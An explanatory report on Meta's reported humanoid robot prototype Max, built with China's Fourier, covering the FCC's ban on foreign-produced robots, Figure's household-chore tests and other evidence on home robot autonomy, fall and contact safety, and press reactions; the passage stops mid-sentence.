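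A group of agencies convened by the White House made the judgment about robots and sent it to the FCC as a National Security Determination on July 27. The law then required the FCC to act (FCC public notice, 2026). The next day, the FCC listed all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" except those with a Conditional Approval from the Department of War.

Many older entries on the list name a company, such as Huawei. The robot entry depends on where the robot is made, an approach the FCC had already taken with drones in December 2025 and home internet routers in March 2026. A robot made in Fourier's factory therefore isn't exempt just because the list doesn't name Fourier or because Meta is American.

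The law firm Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out the definition of a covered robot. Max appears to meet nearly all of it:

| Condition | Max |
|---|---|
| Can move along the ground | Has legs |
| Works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or sensor data | Meant to respond to voices and gestures from several meters away |
| Weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock | Weighs 48 kg |
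| Has a sensor that perceives its surroundings | Has cameras |
| Can connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more | Not reported, but very likely |
| Has software, on board or elsewhere, that controls movement, perception, data collection or remote operation | Has motion-control software and a computer for AI models |

The ban covers only robots that meet every condition, so a household robot with no network connection would be exempt even if it came from China. Meta can hardly leave out the connection, because its Muse agent runs in data centers. Ordinary Wi-Fi is hundreds of times faster than the ban's speed threshold, and a cable or Bluetooth connection also counts if it is fast enough.

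The definition leaves out cars, drones, underwater vehicles, robots fixed in one place and medical devices. The medical exclusion probably covers most of Fourier's rehabilitation machines, but a humanoid for housework is not a medical device.

### Models already on sale

The ban applies only to new models. People can keep using robots they own, and shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC authorized earlier, according to the agency's fact sheet (2026). The ban also doesn't affect sales to the federal government. But a robot that a company had designed, or even stored in a warehouse, before July 28 still falls under the ban if it lacked an authorization, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Max was an unfinished prototype that day and almost certainly had no authorization.

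Meta couldn't avoid this by presenting Max as a new version of an older Fourier humanoid, even if the FCC had authorized the older robot. The FCC's rules bar changes to authorized equipment once it is on the list. The agency has waived that bar for certain software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029, but not for hardware changes. Max's hardware reportedly differs from Fourier's earlier robots, so Max would need its own authorization.

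Sidley points out that without the waiver, companies could not have sent even a minor security patch to robots they had already sold. If the FCC let the waiver lapse in 2029, restrictions meant to protect Americans from hackers would leave older robots in their homes with known flaws.

### Keeping Max in Shanghai, or bringing it to California

The FCC controls what companies import, market and sell in the United States, so it has no authority over a robot that Meta's engineers build, test and keep in Fourier's factory. Under these rules, the engineers could also collect training data there and send it to Meta's researchers without moving the robot.

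Bringing Max to an American laboratory is probably legal too. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots*, a guide for importers, notes that companies may import small batches of unauthorized devices for development and testing, as long as they don't market or sell them. The current limit is 4,000 units, far more than the handful of prototypes Meta seems to have. The location of Meta's August summit, where employees saw Max, isn't publicly known. If the summit was in California, Meta presumably used this exception, which an unauthorized prototype would have needed even before the ban.

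The limits on testing are less clear. A household robot eventually has to be tested in real homes. Lending one to an employee for a month looks like product development, while charging families to join a trial looks much more like a sale. A free public trial that also advertises a coming product would be somewhere in between, and a cautious company would ask the FCC first.

The exception may also shrink. On July 22, six days before the robot ban, the FCC voted to seek comments on further rules. One proposal would cut the research allowance for foreign-produced robots from 4,000 units to 40, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Robots were not yet on the list at the time. An FCC release (2026) mentions drones, drone parts and routers as the main categories listed by place of production, so the agency probably wrote the proposal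 for such categories in general. Robots are now among them, so K&L Gates' reading is reasonable.

Forty robots would be enough for the kind of work Meta describes, but that number would tightly limit a company that wanted to train AI on data from a large fleet. If each robot produced six hours of recordings a day, 40 robots would produce 240 hours and 4,000 would produce 24,000. Meta could put the rest of the fleet in China, but recordings from Shanghai apartments would be less useful for training robots to work in American kitchens.

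Comments are due September 8 and replies September 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The commission would have to vote again before the limit of 40 could take effect.

### Selling a robot made in China

A consumer version of Max from a Chinese factory would need a Conditional Approval. The application must include a full list of parts with their countries of origin, the origin of the design and software, an explanation of why the company doesn't make the robot in the United States, and a dated plan for moving production there. Sidley adds that the company must state how many people it will hire, how many square feet of factory space it will add and how much it will invest, and then report its progress every quarter. A company that breaks its commitments can lose the approval and the right to apply again.

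Some of these questions would be awkward for Fourier. Applicants have to disclose any financing from a foreign government, and funds tied to the Shanghai government have invested in the company. If Meta applied instead, it might not have to describe Fourier's shareholders in the same detail, since the questions about ownership concern the applicant. But the guidance is for companies "producing" robots, which could mean either the company that designs and sells a robot or the one that builds it. Either way, Meta would have to disclose where the robot came from.

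The first approvals for robots went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna on September 9, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* later reported a waiver for foreign-made factory robots at Intel. So the Department of War does grant exemptions, but lawn mowers and factory robots are not much like a humanoid that listens to a family all day.

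Chinese production is the larger problem. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says the ban formally applies to all foreign countries alike but is widely understood to target China. ChinaTechNews' *FCC chair says robot import restrictions aim to boost US production* (2026) reported in August that, under its bans on several kinds of equipment, the FCC has granted waivers to non-Chinese suppliers while effectively shutting out Chinese manufacturers. Meta is not a Chinese manufacturer, and it has the money to promise an American factory. Its best chance of an exemption is therefore probably to treat Chinese production as temporary, which would give up much of the long-term saving from building in China.

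The Department of War must also receive applications by January 1, 2028, less than 13 months from early December 2026. Meta has not announced a consumer robot, and it would need a fairly settled design to list every part. Missing the deadline would close this route under the current guidance, though the government could extend the deadline.

Meta could also sell the robot outside the United States first, because the FCC's rules don't apply there. But Muse launched in the United States, and a company would normally want to introduce an expensive product in its largest and most familiar market.

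### Assembling it somewhere else

Moving the final assembly to Mexico or Vietnam would not help, because a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product", a term from US government purchasing rules. To qualify, the robot has to be made in the United States, and American components have to make up more than 65 percent of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. K&L Gates gives 70 percent for that year, but Sidley, Steptoe and Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* all give 75, so 70 is almost certainly a mistake.

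Suppose Meta assembled the robot in Texas. If *D* is the cost of its domestic components and *F* the cost of its foreign ones, the robot passes only if

*D* / (*D* + *F*) > 0.65, so *D* > 1.86*F*

A robot with $16,000 of Chinese parts would need more than $29,700 of American parts. From 2029 it would need more than $48,000, because the American parts would have to cost more than three times as much as the foreign ones.

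If all the actuators came from abroad, the robot would fail the domestic-content test even if every other part were American. McKinsey estimates that actuators account for at least 40 percent of the cost of the parts, so the domestic share could not exceed 60 percent.

Replacing Chinese parts with Japanese or German ones wouldn't improve the score, since Sidley notes that parts from allied countries also count as foreign. A company could pay far more to avoid Chinese suppliers and still have a robot that counts as foreign.

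Two details could make the test easier to pass. In federal purchasing, the test applies to the components that go directly into the finished product and generally doesn't trace the materials inside them, so an actuator made in Ohio might count as American even if its magnets are Chinese. How much of the work has to happen in the United States is also debatable. Attaching the head to an otherwise complete robot would surely not be enough, but building the limbs, wiring them and installing the software might be.

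This test doesn't depend on where the robot was designed, so Meta could keep the body it developed with Fourier and have an American contractor build it, if Meta could find enough American parts. That would preserve much of the value of the work in Shanghai, including the engineers' experience with Max and Max 2.

### New rules for American firms that use Chinese parts

A Chinese actuator or battery imported separately is not a covered robot. American robot makers can keep buying such parts, but a new model with too many of them will count as foreign and need an exemption. The ban could therefore affect companies that have never ordered a finished robot from China.

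A separate FCC order, in force since October 13, concerns parts from companies on the Covered List. Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box* explains that the FCC will no longer authorize a device with a "logic-bearing" component from such a company if it would have refused the same device from that company. The term covers practically any part with digital electronics. A camera module could qualify, and so could a Fourier joint, because it contains drive electronics, but a bare magnet or gear would not.

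The list doesn't name Fourier, so an American company can still use Fourier's joints in its robots under this order. If the government added Fourier to the list, the joints could become unusable in new American models, even those that passed the 65 percent test. Meta would therefore have good reason to design a product so that it could change suppliers.

The July proposals would also add paperwork. K&L Gates reports that companies might have to list all of a product's hardware and software when they apply for authorization. A large company like Meta could do this fairly easily, but a startup that buys ready-made joints may not know who made every chip inside them.

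### The security case

The government warns in its determination that foreign intelligence services could watch Americans through robots or take control of the machines remotely. It also warns that depending on foreign robots would leave the country vulnerable if supplies stopped.

A robot like Max would make the first two dangers more serious. It would have to listen and watch for much of the day to respond to people across a room. Hackers could use it to film a family, as they can with a hacked vacuum cleaner, and also to unlock the front door. Engineers keep such a robot gentle partly through software limits, which an intruder with full control could remove.

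K&L Gates describes three examples of these risks that the agencies cited. Early in 2026, a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots around the world (reportedly as many as 7,000), including their cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes. In September 2025, someone made public a way to take over Unitree robots and use each one to look for more nearby. An April 2025 report identified a possible backdoor, or hidden means of access, in foreign-made four-legged robots.

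These cases are strong evidence that many robots on the market are insecure, but weaker evidence that the country of manufacture is the reason. Careless programming can leave an American robot just as open to intruders, and the flaws in the first two cases, as K&L Gates describes them, could exist without a foreign government having planted them. The backdoor would be more worrying in this respect, because a manufacturer or government could have put it there on purpose, but the report called it only *potentially* preinstalled.

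The ban is also a rather blunt way to deal with such flaws. It exempts a robot with enough American parts even if a Chinese company wrote all its software, and it covers a robot from a Chinese factory even if Meta wrote all the software and outside experts tested it. The Department of War can consider software when it decides on an exemption, but companies that pass the parts test don't have to apply for one. A rule aimed mainly at hacking would require security tests for every connected robot and prompt fixes for any flaws found.

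A supplier's location does matter for some threats. A factory can alter a chip or a joint's firmware in ways that are hard for a buyer to detect, and a supplier that answers to a foreign government may be unable to refuse an order. These risks apply to Max. Fourier may have written the robot's motion-control software, and even if Meta wrote it, Fourier's joint modules contain their own electronics. Meta could inspect a few prototypes closely, but checking every unit of a mass-produced robot would be much harder.

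The ban makes more sense as a way to bring production to the United States. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in August that "now is the time to onshore a lot of the investment", and that he didn't want the country to have millions of risky devices in five years. Acting before people depend on the machines is sensible, since removing them later would be expensive. But the ban may also make Americans wait longer for household robots and pay more for them.

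### Is the ban too broad?

Much of the criticism concerns robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. ChinaTechNews' *US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (2026) said the definition was so broad that it covered Roombas. The government probably included vacuums deliberately, although Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggested that it may have done so inadvertently. The FCC's FAQ confirms that the ban covers them, and one of the agencies' main examples was a flaw in household robots.

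The restrictions' breadth is easier to defend as protection against spying than against physical danger. A vacuum with a camera can map a bedroom as well as a humanoid can, but it can't do much physical harm if someone takes control of it. The 4.4-pound weight threshold doesn't separate the two, because many vacuums weigh more. This hardly matters for Max, since any sensible rule about dangerous household robots would cover a 48-kilogram machine with hands.

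The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, an American trade group, welcomed the ban and called the threat "real and documented", according to UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears*. Some of its members would benefit from less Chinese competition. But the group accepts that restrictions alone won't create an American industry. Robbins (2026) testified to Congress on its behalf six days before the ban and asked for investment in rare-earth magnets, financing and worker training.

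This is the more serious problem for Meta. Fox News' *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen*, an opinion article that favors restrictions, concedes that manufacturers outside China don't yet make robot motors and magnets competitively. The ban gives companies a strong reason to build factories for these parts, but the 75 percent threshold takes effect in 2029 even if American suppliers aren't ready by then.

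Drone exports give an early indication of how a listing can affect sales. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 percent from a year earlier after the FCC listed those of DJI, the leading Chinese maker. The market for household humanoids is much smaller, so there are few sales to lose. A listing would mainly discourage companies from launching new products.

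### Beijing's response and other measures in Washington

China objected within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of protectionism and of stretching national security to target Chinese companies. According to ChinaTechNews' *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026), the Commerce Ministry threatened on July 30 to "resolutely retaliate" if the ban went ahead. President Xi Jinping was due to visit President Trump in September, which gave both sides a reason to bargain over the measure.

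China could hurt American robot makers by withholding magnets, which already require a Chinese export license. That would also hurt Chinese suppliers. Meta might have less trouble building a robot in Shanghai than in Texas, at least if China restricted only exports of parts. Such a restriction would therefore favor keeping production in China, while American rules favor moving it to the United States.

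Congress took up the subject before the FCC acted. On June 3, members of both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would have national security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other rival countries, according to The Washington Times (2026). Such a review could lead to restrictions on particular manufacturers. The American Security Robotics Act, from Senators Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton, would stop the federal government from buying or operating most Chinese humanoids. It would cover federal purchases, which the FCC's ban exempts, but would have little effect on a robot meant for homes.

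The Commerce Department has separately investigated imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232, a law that allows the president to impose tariffs on national security grounds. Unlike the FCC's ban, tariffs could affect Meta by raising the price of Chinese parts in a robot assembled in the United States, though they would matter little for a few prototypes.

None of these measures mentions Max, and neither government appears to have commented publicly on the project. The Information's original story probably discussed the ban, since the FCC is among its subject tags.

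## How close are humanoid robots to doing housework?

Humanoid robots can now do a few chores in homes they have never entered, but they fail too often to work unsupervised. In the strongest public test of 2026, Figure's robots succeeded in 56 percent of their attempts to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Meta has published no results for Max.

Some headlines suggested that Max can already do chores. Engadget's was *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores* (2026), and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) used "chore-performing" in its headline. The Newsroom America text describes Max only as "designed to help with household chores", which is closer to the original story, in which housework was the goal. Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, was more careful and described a household launch as far off.

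### One request, step by step

How Max would handle an instruction like "put the bottle in the fridge" isn't public, but Figure has described the design of its own AI, Helix, in some detail, and other humanoids work in broadly similar ways.

The robot first turns speech into text. It then has to connect "the bottle" with a real object. If there are two bottles on the table, it should ask which one.

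Next it has to find the bottle in three dimensions. A vision model can mark the pixels that show the bottle, but a single picture doesn't directly give its distance. Many robots compare the views from two cameras, as people do with two eyes. If the cameras are 6 centimeters apart and have a focal length of 600 pixels, a bottle 1.5 meters away appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, with a shift of

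600 × 0.06 m / 1.5 m = 24 pixels

An error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 6 centimeters, which is enough to miss the bottle. From half a meter away, the same error changes the estimate by less than a centimeter, so the robot has to keep updating its estimate as it approaches.

A planning model then breaks the request into steps, such as walking to the table, grasping the bottle, walking to the fridge and opening the door. The plan must also leave one hand free for the door. Figure's *Helix* describes a system with a slow part that interprets the scene and the goal, and a fast part that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times per second.

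These two parts form a vision-language-action model. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, so it already links the word "bottle" to what a bottle looks like. They then train it to output movements. The model typically produces a short sequence of joint positions, the robot carries out some of them, and the model uses new camera images to produce the next sequence.

The original Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the next version, in which one model controls the whole robot, from the legs to the individual fingers. It uses cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and measurements of the robot's own posture. The palm cameras are useful because a hand closing around a bottle hides the bottle from the head cameras.

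Opening the fridge is also a test of balance. If the robot pulls the handle with 30 newtons at a height of one meter, the door pulls back just as hard and tips the robot forward. For a 48-kilogram robot like Max, the point where its weight presses on the floor has to move toward the fridge by

30 N × 1 m / (48 kg × 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 0.06 m

or 6 centimeters, a large part of the length of a small foot. The robot can lean back to make up for this, but the pull stops suddenly when the door's seal gives way, and it then has to straighten up quickly. In Helix 02, a separate low-level controller handles balance.

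Finally, the robot has to detect whether it has succeeded. Touch sensors can show that the hand is empty, and a camera can show that the door has swung open again. But a closed fridge looks the same before and after the bottle goes in, so a robot that uses only the current image could start the job again. *MOST* (2026) addresses this problem with a model that keeps a record of the state of objects and the robot's progress through the task.

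### How the models learn

Teleoperation gives the most direct training data. The operator often wears a virtual reality headset and holds hand controllers while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The developers then train the model to predict the operator's next movement from each image. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 200 recordings for each of 12 fairly simple tabletop tasks and trained a separate model for every task. If each recording took a minute, that would be 40 hours of demonstrations.

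A well-known weakness of this method is that the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because skilled operators make few. A robot that drifts a centimeter off course soon sees images unlike those in its training data, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

Video of people covers far more homes, but it contains no joint commands, and human hands are shaped differently from a robot's. Figure still based its newest model on such video. Its dataset, Index, comes from an app where people upload recordings of everyday activities. According to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the app had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries when Figure announced it in August, and Figure had paid contributors $15 million. By early September they were uploading 35 minutes of video every second, equivalent to 2,100 people filming nonstop. Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence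 partly for its founders' work on training robots with video of people.

Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* experiment hinted that such transfer was possible. The company reported that its robots could navigate cluttered rooms and follow requests such as "go to the fridge" after training only on first-person human video. However, walking to a fridge is much easier than putting something inside it, because the robot hardly has to touch anything.

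Simulation works best for walking and balance, because the physics are simpler than those of a bedsheet. Figure trained Helix 02's balance controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. The environments differed randomly in their physical properties, which in this kind of training can include how slippery the floor is or how heavy the robot's limbs are. A controller that copes with all these variations has a good chance of working on the real robot.

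Developers often combine the methods. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of tests for simulated and real robots, the training data for hanging three mugs on a rack came from teleoperation, and a computer generated the data for folding clothes.

Generalization, the ability to do a familiar task in a new place or with new objects, is the hardest thing to get from any of these sources. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, called this a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of the field, is optimistic that models trained on internet data can recognize an almost unlimited variety of household items. But a robot that recognizes a wet wine glass may still grip it too hard or too loosely.

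### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested how well its Figure 03 humanoids could do chores in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robots do three chores in them with a new model, Helix 2.5. Figure kept the homes' own sofas and beds, and had collected no training data in any of the homes. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding didn't appear in the training data for the three tasks.

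Li (2026), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, gives the full results. Each task had 140 trials:

| Task | Requirement | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, quilt the right way round, flat and pulled up | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 | 40% |
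| Total | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

A robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed the trial, as did one that ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety. With 140 trials per task, chance could shift each success rate by about eight percentage points in either direction.

Figure calls the test "zero-shot", a term that usually means doing something without any examples, but here means only that the homes and objects were new to the robots. The robots had practiced all three chores elsewhere, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out, so the test doesn't show that they could do a fourth chore on request.

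The most convincing evidence comes from a second model that Figure trained with the same design and the same data for the three tasks, but without Index. It succeeded in only about 9 percent of trials. Because nothing else differed, the human recordings almost certainly account for most of the improvement. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so the recordings mostly showed other activities. This is encouraging for Meta, which also hopes to learn from recordings of people.

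Figure's robots were slow at housework in the company's video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) timed them at about a minute and a half to tidy a room and more than five minutes to fold four towels, which a person could fold in about a minute. Someone in the video also helped by handing the robot the basket for the toys.

Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), also released four hours of footage from the homes. The footage makes the result easier to check than a short edited clip would, but Figure chose the homes, ran the trials and counted the successes. Li found that the homes looked much like 30 well-lit show apartments. A family home would have charging cables in the sofa, half-built toys that the robot must not disturb, and probably a dog.

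Two people with competing robotics projects criticized the result. Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization, and that Figure's robots fail nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur, said the numbers prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalize at all. Zhao is right about what customers need, but Ensslen's conclusion goes too far. The model made 94 beds in new homes, so some of what it learned must have carried over.

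Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell each time. The results of the three smaller runs predicted the result of the largest very accurately. But these results can't show how much data it would take to get from 56 percent to 95, because they measure prediction errors rather than failed chores and cover only three doublings.

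### Ten steps at 95 percent

Long chores are hard partly because small risks add up. Putting the bottle in the fridge takes about ten steps: finding the bottle, walking to it, reaching, grasping, lifting, walking to the fridge, opening the door, placing the bottle, letting go and closing the door. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the robot can't correct a mistake, all ten succeed with a probability of

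0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So a robot that is quite reliable at every step fails at four requests out of ten.

Recovery changes this a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds at the first try, and *q* the share of failures that the robot notices and can still fix. If it gets one more try with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability

*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

With *p* at 0.95 and *q* at 1, *r* is 0.9975, and a ten-step task succeeds about 98 percent of the time. If the robot catches and fixes only half of its failures, the task succeeds 77 percent of the time.

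The calculation treats the second try as independent of the first, which is optimistic. A bottle that slipped because it was wet will probably slip again unless the robot changes its grip. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass bottle on a tile floor, also allow no second try.

Helix 2.5 can recover from some mistakes. In one case that 智东西 describes, the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. It can also step back or walk around to the other side of a bed. Even with these corrections, putting away about 14 toys at a success rate of 40 percent implies a reliability per toy of roughly

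0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

The robot fails on roughly one toy in 16, though this figure is imprecise because some trials may have failed for lack of time. To tidy the whole room 95 percent of the time, it would need to handle each toy correctly 99.6 percent of the time, which means failing on about one toy in 270.

Some robots may already be that reliable at a narrower task. Sunday Robotics reported that its model ACT-2 folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1 percent) without help. Li notes that this result isn't directly comparable to Figure's, because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment, while Figure's robots had to fold four towels in a row. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Figure's robots. But the garments, rooms and robots were different, and Sunday's robot, Memo, moves on wheels.

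### Simulated kitchens

Independent evidence comes mostly from simulation, where different teams can run the same test. *RoboCasa365* (2026) is a widely used set of kitchen tasks. Some need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and others combine several, such as taking a strawberry from the fridge and putting it on a pancake on the dining counter. The simulated robot is usually an arm on a wheeled base, so the tests leave out walking and balance.

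*LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) presents a model that chooses among possible actions by predicting their results. The benchmark's maintainer, rather than the model's developers, ran the test, and the model succeeded in 354 of 1,500 trials, or 23.6 percent. It succeeded 97 percent of the time at moving objects from the sink to the counter but only 13 percent of the time at turning off the stove, and it never succeeded at fetching toasted bread.

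Other models do better, at least in their own developers' tests. *ZimaBlue* (2026) averaged a 78 percent success rate on tasks that need one skill. At that rate for each of its four parts, the pancake task would succeed 37 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 20 percent. It may have been lower partly because the model hadn't trained on that combination.

The table compares ZimaBlue with MOST, the model that remembers its progress, on longer tasks that both had trained on:

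| Simulated task | ZimaBlue, September 2026 | MOST, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load the dishwasher | 54% | 97% |
| Boil a kettle | 50% | 90% |
| Fetch toasted bread | 28% | 87% |
| Deliver a straw | 32% | 73% |
| Soak a pan | 78% | 73% |
| Pack identical lunches | 6% | 40% |

The two teams may have used different training data, so MOST's design may not explain the whole difference. Still, the improvement is what the compounding calculation would predict for a robot that keeps better track of its task. The best results on such tasks are rising quickly, so a success rate from early 2026 is already a poor guide to what the best models can do.

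Longer tasks remain difficult. BEHAVIOR, another benchmark, simulates whole household activities and has an annual competition. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that one 2025 entry, SimpleAI Robot, completed 14 percent of its trials.

Success in simulation also tends to overstate what a real robot can do, because simulators are poor at reproducing things like a sticky drawer or a bag of rice that changes shape in the hand. But a simulated kitchen can also be unfairly hard, for example if the robot gets only a low-resolution picture.

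### What NEO, Figure's robots and Optimus have shown

Videos are a bad way to compare robots. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website about AI, looked at ten popular videos from robot makers in October. Only three, all from Figure, were labeled as showing a robot acting on its own. Five had no such information, and no video indicated when a person was in control. The sample is small, but anyone can repeat the check.

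| | NEO (1X) | Figure 02 and 03 | Optimus (Tesla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstrations | Video of its hands, July 2026 | Tidying a living room, March 2026 | Video of household chores, May 2025 |
| Teleoperated work | Most of the harder chores | Not allowed in the 30-home test | Recordings for training; serving drinks at a 2024 event |
| Autonomous work | Basic functions | 237 of 420 chores in unfamiliar homes | No comparable home test |
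| Availability | Pre-orders, with US deliveries due to start in 2026 | More than 350 Figure 03 robots built | Not on general sale when 2026 began |

NEO is the closest of the three to being a household product, but it depends heavily on human operators. Its maker, the Norwegian-American company 1X, plans to let owners schedule remote help from experts for tasks the robot can't do alone. 凤凰网 reports that operators in virtual reality headsets have handled almost every moderately difficult task, including fetching water from a fridge, loading a dishwasher and folding a sweater. Mielnik (2026) notes in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that this raises privacy concerns because an operator can see into the owner's home.

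Each of NEO's hands has 25 degrees of freedom, counting the wrist, and tendons that work somewhat like those in a human hand. Sensors in the hand can detect that a grape is about to slip, so the robot can support it from below without squeezing harder. But 钟 (2026), citing Wired, reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements in the July video. Vargas (2026) concludes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before such hardware can handle everyday chores.

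Teleoperation shows that a robot's body is capable of a task. If a person can load a dishwasher by controlling NEO remotely, better software could in principle do the same with the same hands. Teleoperation also lets 1X collect training data in real homes. But unless one operator can look after many robots, it mostly moves the labor of housework to someone else.

On October 2, 1X was still taking pre-orders and promising US deliveries in 2026, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch"), an October 25 article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026), describes a robot on sale that an operator controls. Neither source shows that ordinary customers had received a humanoid robot.

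Figure has the best evidence of autonomy. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo* covered a living-room demonstration that used Helix 02, which needed training data from the place where it would work. In the 30-home test, three chores no longer required such data. According to Li, Figure has built more than 350 of its Figure 03 robots and can produce one per hour, but they aren't necessarily working in homes.

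During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, Figure AI's Figure 02 robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. This was much easier than tidying a bedroom, because the parts were all alike and arrived in the same place. Salvador reports that BMW also added safety barriers around the robot.

Tesla has shown much less about Optimus's abilities in homes. In its May 2025 video, the robot stirred a pot, vacuumed and took out the trash, but the video doesn't show how often the robot fails. People remotely assisted the Optimus robots that served drinks to guests at a Tesla event in October 2024. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that workers wearing sensor equipment demonstrate tasks such as sorting objects and using power tools so that Optimus can learn to imitate them. In January 2026, Elon Musk said he expected Tesla to sell the robot to the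 public by the end of 2027.

1X's approach may be the more realistic model for Max in the short term. Meta could put the robot in homes before its AI can do the work, have human operators handle difficult tasks, and train the AI on the recordings. But given its history on privacy, Meta might find it hard to persuade families to let its employees see inside their homes.

### The trouble with switching it off

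When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory robot arm, which has a fixed base, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid that loses power may fall, and locking its joints wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a rigid robot still falls if it is mid-step.

The robot could kneel before its power goes off. If kneeling lowered Max's center of mass from 0.75 to 0.4 meters, a fall would release at most

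48 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.4 m ≈ 190 joules

or a little over half of the 350 joules for a fall from standing. But kneeling takes a second or two, and a hand that is squeezing someone's fingers has to let go at once. A good design would therefore make the arms go soft immediately while the legs stayed powered. The remaining difficulty is a fault in the balance software, the leg motors or the battery, which would leave the robot unable to kneel.

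Designers can also make falls less harmful. 1X has kept NEO's weight to about 30 kilograms and covered it in soft material. A wheeled robot with a heavy base avoids most falls. BMW uses barriers to keep people away from its robots, but that won't work in a home kitchen.

Safety standards don't yet cover humanoid robots well. ISO, the international standards organization, published ISO 13482 for personal care robots in 2014. The standard covers robots that do household work, but it predates current humanoids and offers little guidance on robots that collapse when they lose power. ISO has since begun revising it.

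In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a newer, more relevant standard, ISO 25785-1, which sets safety requirements for robots that have to balance actively, including ones with legs. New ISO standards often take about three years. This one is for industrial robots, so even a finished version wouldn't cover homes, where untrained people, including toddlers, may be near the robot. Also in 2025, a study group of the engineering association IEEE identified stability as a major gap in the standards for humanoids.

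Standards for contact are more mature, but they also concern workplaces. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 recommends limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for a hand and 65 for the face. Fourier's GR-3 can push with up to 143 newtons, so it could exceed both limits. ISO based these values on adults, so a company that wants to sell a household robot would have to work out its own, lower limits for children.

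## How was the news received, and what business did commentators see in it?

Most outlets treated Max as an interesting experiment that was far from ready for home use. The sharper reactions were about Meta. Some writers expected the company to use a robot to sell AI subscriptions, and others disliked the idea of Meta's cameras in people's houses. The subscription theory is plausible, but Meta has not announced a product or a price, and expensive hardware makes the plan harder to carry out than its critics suggest.

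### The technology press

Much of the early coverage, including Engadget's and Pal's articles, mainly retold The Information's story. Some outlets had no picture of the robot. Notebookcheck used an AI-generated one, and PCWPlus ran a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg. Writers were therefore reacting more to the idea of a Meta robot than to the machine.

Hintze doubted that such a robot would be useful at home any time soon, and wrote that anyone who has visited a trade fair like IFA in Berlin knows humanoid prototypes can still disappoint. Sandle was friendlier and compared Max to Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, but pointed out that it would have to avoid tripping over the laundry basket. In *Meta soll mit dem chinesischen Start-up Fourier einen humanoiden Roboter gebaut haben*, an article for the German web magazine Dr. Web, Seyfferth (2026) treated the US ban on foreign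 robots as an important part of the story.

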